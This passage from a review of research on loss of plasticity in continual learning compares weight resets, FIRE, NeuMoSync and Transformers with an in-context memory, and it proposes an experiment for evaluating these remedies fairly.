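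Accuracy rose most for a small network learning to recognise textures, from 57.9% to 60.4%. On the same textures, a larger network, ResNet-50, reached about the same accuracy as before in 129 passes through the data instead of 218. On brain scans, the small network was slightly less accurate with every version, reaching 95.3% at best compared with 96.1%. Some of the gains may be luck, because the significance tests compared the best of twelve versions with a single baseline.

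It is also unclear whether the method restores plasticity. Coetzer and colleagues argue that weights near zero have negligible gradients, but the gradient for a unit's incoming weight is $\delta x_i$, which does not depend on that weight's size. Trained weights also usually average close to zero, so moving the smallest ones to the average hardly changes them. Such a small change would explain why the method preserves old features, but not why it should make the network learn faster. Resets that drew much larger random values consistently made results worse. The study tested only one transfer and trained no network from scratch, so it measures neither the total gain from pretraining nor a late decline.

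Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, make a larger change but try to keep it as small as their goal allows. They look for the matrix $\widetilde{W}$ closest to a layer's weights $W$ whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert W - \widetilde{W} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \widetilde{W}^\top \widetilde{W} = I$$

The solution is $W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$, which keeps the directions the layer responds to but makes them all equally strong. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers proved that weights close to this form limit the loss's curvature and keep the features varied. Approximating the solution takes five short rounds of matrix multiplication and adds less than 1% to training time.

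Applied to the tiny network, the method changes $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$ to $a = b = 1$, which keeps the output the same and removes the steep curvature. The output stays correct only by luck, since it would have been 1 even if the correct output were 3. In a real network, the method discards what the network had learned about how strong each direction should be.

Han, Park and colleagues compare several methods with a full reset, and let every method keep training on old data. The reset network starts fresh with the same data, so the comparison shows the gain from earlier training. In image classification, accuracy dropped sharply after each full reset but little or not at all after *FIRE*, which usually ended with the best results. Continual backpropagation and two similar methods did poorly. This conflicts with Dohare and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, but the networks and training schedules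 differed. A method may also help a network fit new training data more than it improves accuracy on unseen images.

The result was different for a language model with 100 million weights, trained first on Wikipedia text and then on a mixture of that text and other web pages. The reset model did not overtake the untreated one, because it lost too much useful knowledge. But its disadvantage shrank as the first phase of training got longer, which would be expected if the gain from earlier training was disappearing. *FIRE* did better than both, even after the longest first phase. However, this experiment changed the data only once, and the image experiments had at most 20 stages.

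### Neuromodulation

In the brain, neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole groups of cells respond and learn. *NeuMoSync* applies this idea to artificial networks. A small controller network receives the current input and a summary of every unit's position and recent activity. For each unit, it computes four numbers that change how the unit works.

Two of these numbers combine the unit's current weights $\theta$ with a slow-moving average of its past weights $\phi$:

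$$w = \alpha_1 \theta + \alpha_2 \phi$$

The third sets how much of a negative input the unit passes on, and the fourth is added to its output. Gradient descent trains the controller together with the rest of the network. The slow average can preserve what the network learned from earlier tasks while the current weights change quickly, so the design is meant to keep both the gain and the ability to learn.

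The paper also measures both the gain and the ability to learn. On its three plasticity tests, accuracy showed no lasting decline over the sequence of tasks. The paper separately measures the gain over a fresh network of the same kind during the first fifth of training on each task, and the table shows the average in percentage points.

| Task sequence | Continual backpropagation | Regenerative regularisation with elastic weight consolidation | NeuMoSync |
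|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, MNIST | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| Random labels, CIFAR-10 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Shuffled labels, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| Permuted digits | 17.1 | 12.7 | 17.7 |
| New classes, CIFAR-100 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| Pairs of classes, Tiny ImageNet | 1.9 | 0.1 | 3.3 |

NeuMoSync had the largest gain on every sequence, but its lead over continual backpropagation on permuted digits and CIFAR-100 is smaller than the uncertainty. The other two methods also kept some gain on average. NeuMoSync's gains of 7.2 and 4.8 points on random labels are surprising, because the answers to earlier tasks cannot help there. *NeuMoSync* suggests that the network learned how to memorise. If so, even unrelated tasks can produce forward transfer, because the network can carry over a way of learning instead of features.

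A network that gains over a fresh network of the same kind can still learn more slowly than a fresh network of another kind. On pairs of Tiny ImageNet classes, NeuMoSync averaged 70.4% over the early training steps after learning other tasks, while a fresh network with the settings used for regenerative regularisation and elastic weight consolidation averaged 72.5%. The published gains are also averages over the whole task sequence, so the gain could be large on early tasks and smaller on later ones.

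### Transformers with a memory in their input

A Transformer can sometimes learn a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. If a network could handle new tasks entirely this way, it would not matter whether its weights could still change.

*Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* is relevant to this possibility but does not test it directly. Its Transformers took as input the latest 100 examples with their answers, followed by a new question, whereas ordinary replay uses stored examples as extra training data. Gradient descent updated the weights throughout.

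The researchers tested networks on 1,000 versions of the bit-flipping problem, 7,000 permutations of small digit images, and 5,000 tasks of predicting future rewards in a simple chain of states. An ordinary network got worse on all three problems. The Transformer improved and showed no later decline, and on the digits it needed only about 70,000 weights, compared with 8 million for the ordinary network. On two of the problems, the researchers also gave the same memory to an ordinary network and a recurrent one, but neither showed clear signs of learning.

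The results show that a Transformer can train on thousands of tasks without getting worse at new ones of the same kind, but its weights may still have become less plastic. If it had learned a general procedure for solving such tasks from 100 examples, later tasks would require few changes to its weights, and a loss of plasticity could go unnoticed. The researchers offer this explanation, in-context learning, only as a conjecture. Freezing the weights late in the sequence would test it, because a model that learns in context should still cope with a new permutation. Training an unfrozen copy on a different kind of problem would show whether the model can still learn by changing its weights.

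There is also evidence that Transformers are not generally immune to losing the ability to learn. The language models that became worse at learning Vietnamese were Transformers too, and much larger ones. They were tested on how well they learned through weight updates over billions of tokens, and a short memory in the input cannot replace that kind of learning.

### An experiment that would compare the remedies

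The existing studies measure different parts of the rise and fall.

| Study | Comparison with a fresh network | Length of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Dohare and colleagues, Continual ImageNet | first task only | 5,000 tasks |
| Dohare and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | at every stage | 20 stages |
| Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy | first task only | up to 500 tasks |
| Han, Bordt and colleagues | none | one change of task |
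| Coetzer and colleagues | none | one change of task |
| Han, Park and colleagues | full reset | up to 20 stages |
| *NeuMoSync* | average over all tasks | several sequences of tasks |
| *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* | first task only | up to 7,000 tasks |

A fair comparison would test every remedy on two long sequences, one of related tasks, such as telling apart pairs of objects in photographs, and one of tasks that share as little as possible, such as learning random labels for new images each time. Erasing old knowledge harms later learning only in the first sequence, while lost plasticity harms it in both. A remedy tested only on random labels could therefore do very well even if it were no better than a full reset.

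At regular intervals, the experimenters would train a fresh network on the current task, with a learning rate chosen for training from scratch. They should compare every remedy with this same baseline, because fresh networks can differ a lot, as the Tiny ImageNet figures show. Training a fresh network on every hundredth task would add only about 1% to the compute for a run.

Researchers testing these remedies would record the whole learning curve, since a gain over the first few mini-batches can vanish by the end of training. They would also train a copy of each network with its remedy switched off, because a penalty can slow learning while it is active.

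Dohare and colleagues chose their settings by average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks of Continual ImageNet, which is impossible when later tasks have not yet arrived. Tuning every remedy on a separate set of tasks, with the same amount of computation for each, would avoid this problem. That set must be long enough to show a decline in the ability to learn, or the tuning will favour remedies that are too weak.

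The task sequence should run at least until the untreated network has declined enough to fall behind the fresh network. The treated networks should then train for several times as long, because a shorter test would not distinguish a remedy that prevents the decline from one that only postpones it. On the related tasks, a successfully treated network would match the untreated network's early lead and still be ahead of the fresh network at the end. On the unrelated tasks, it would only have to avoid falling behind the fresh network.
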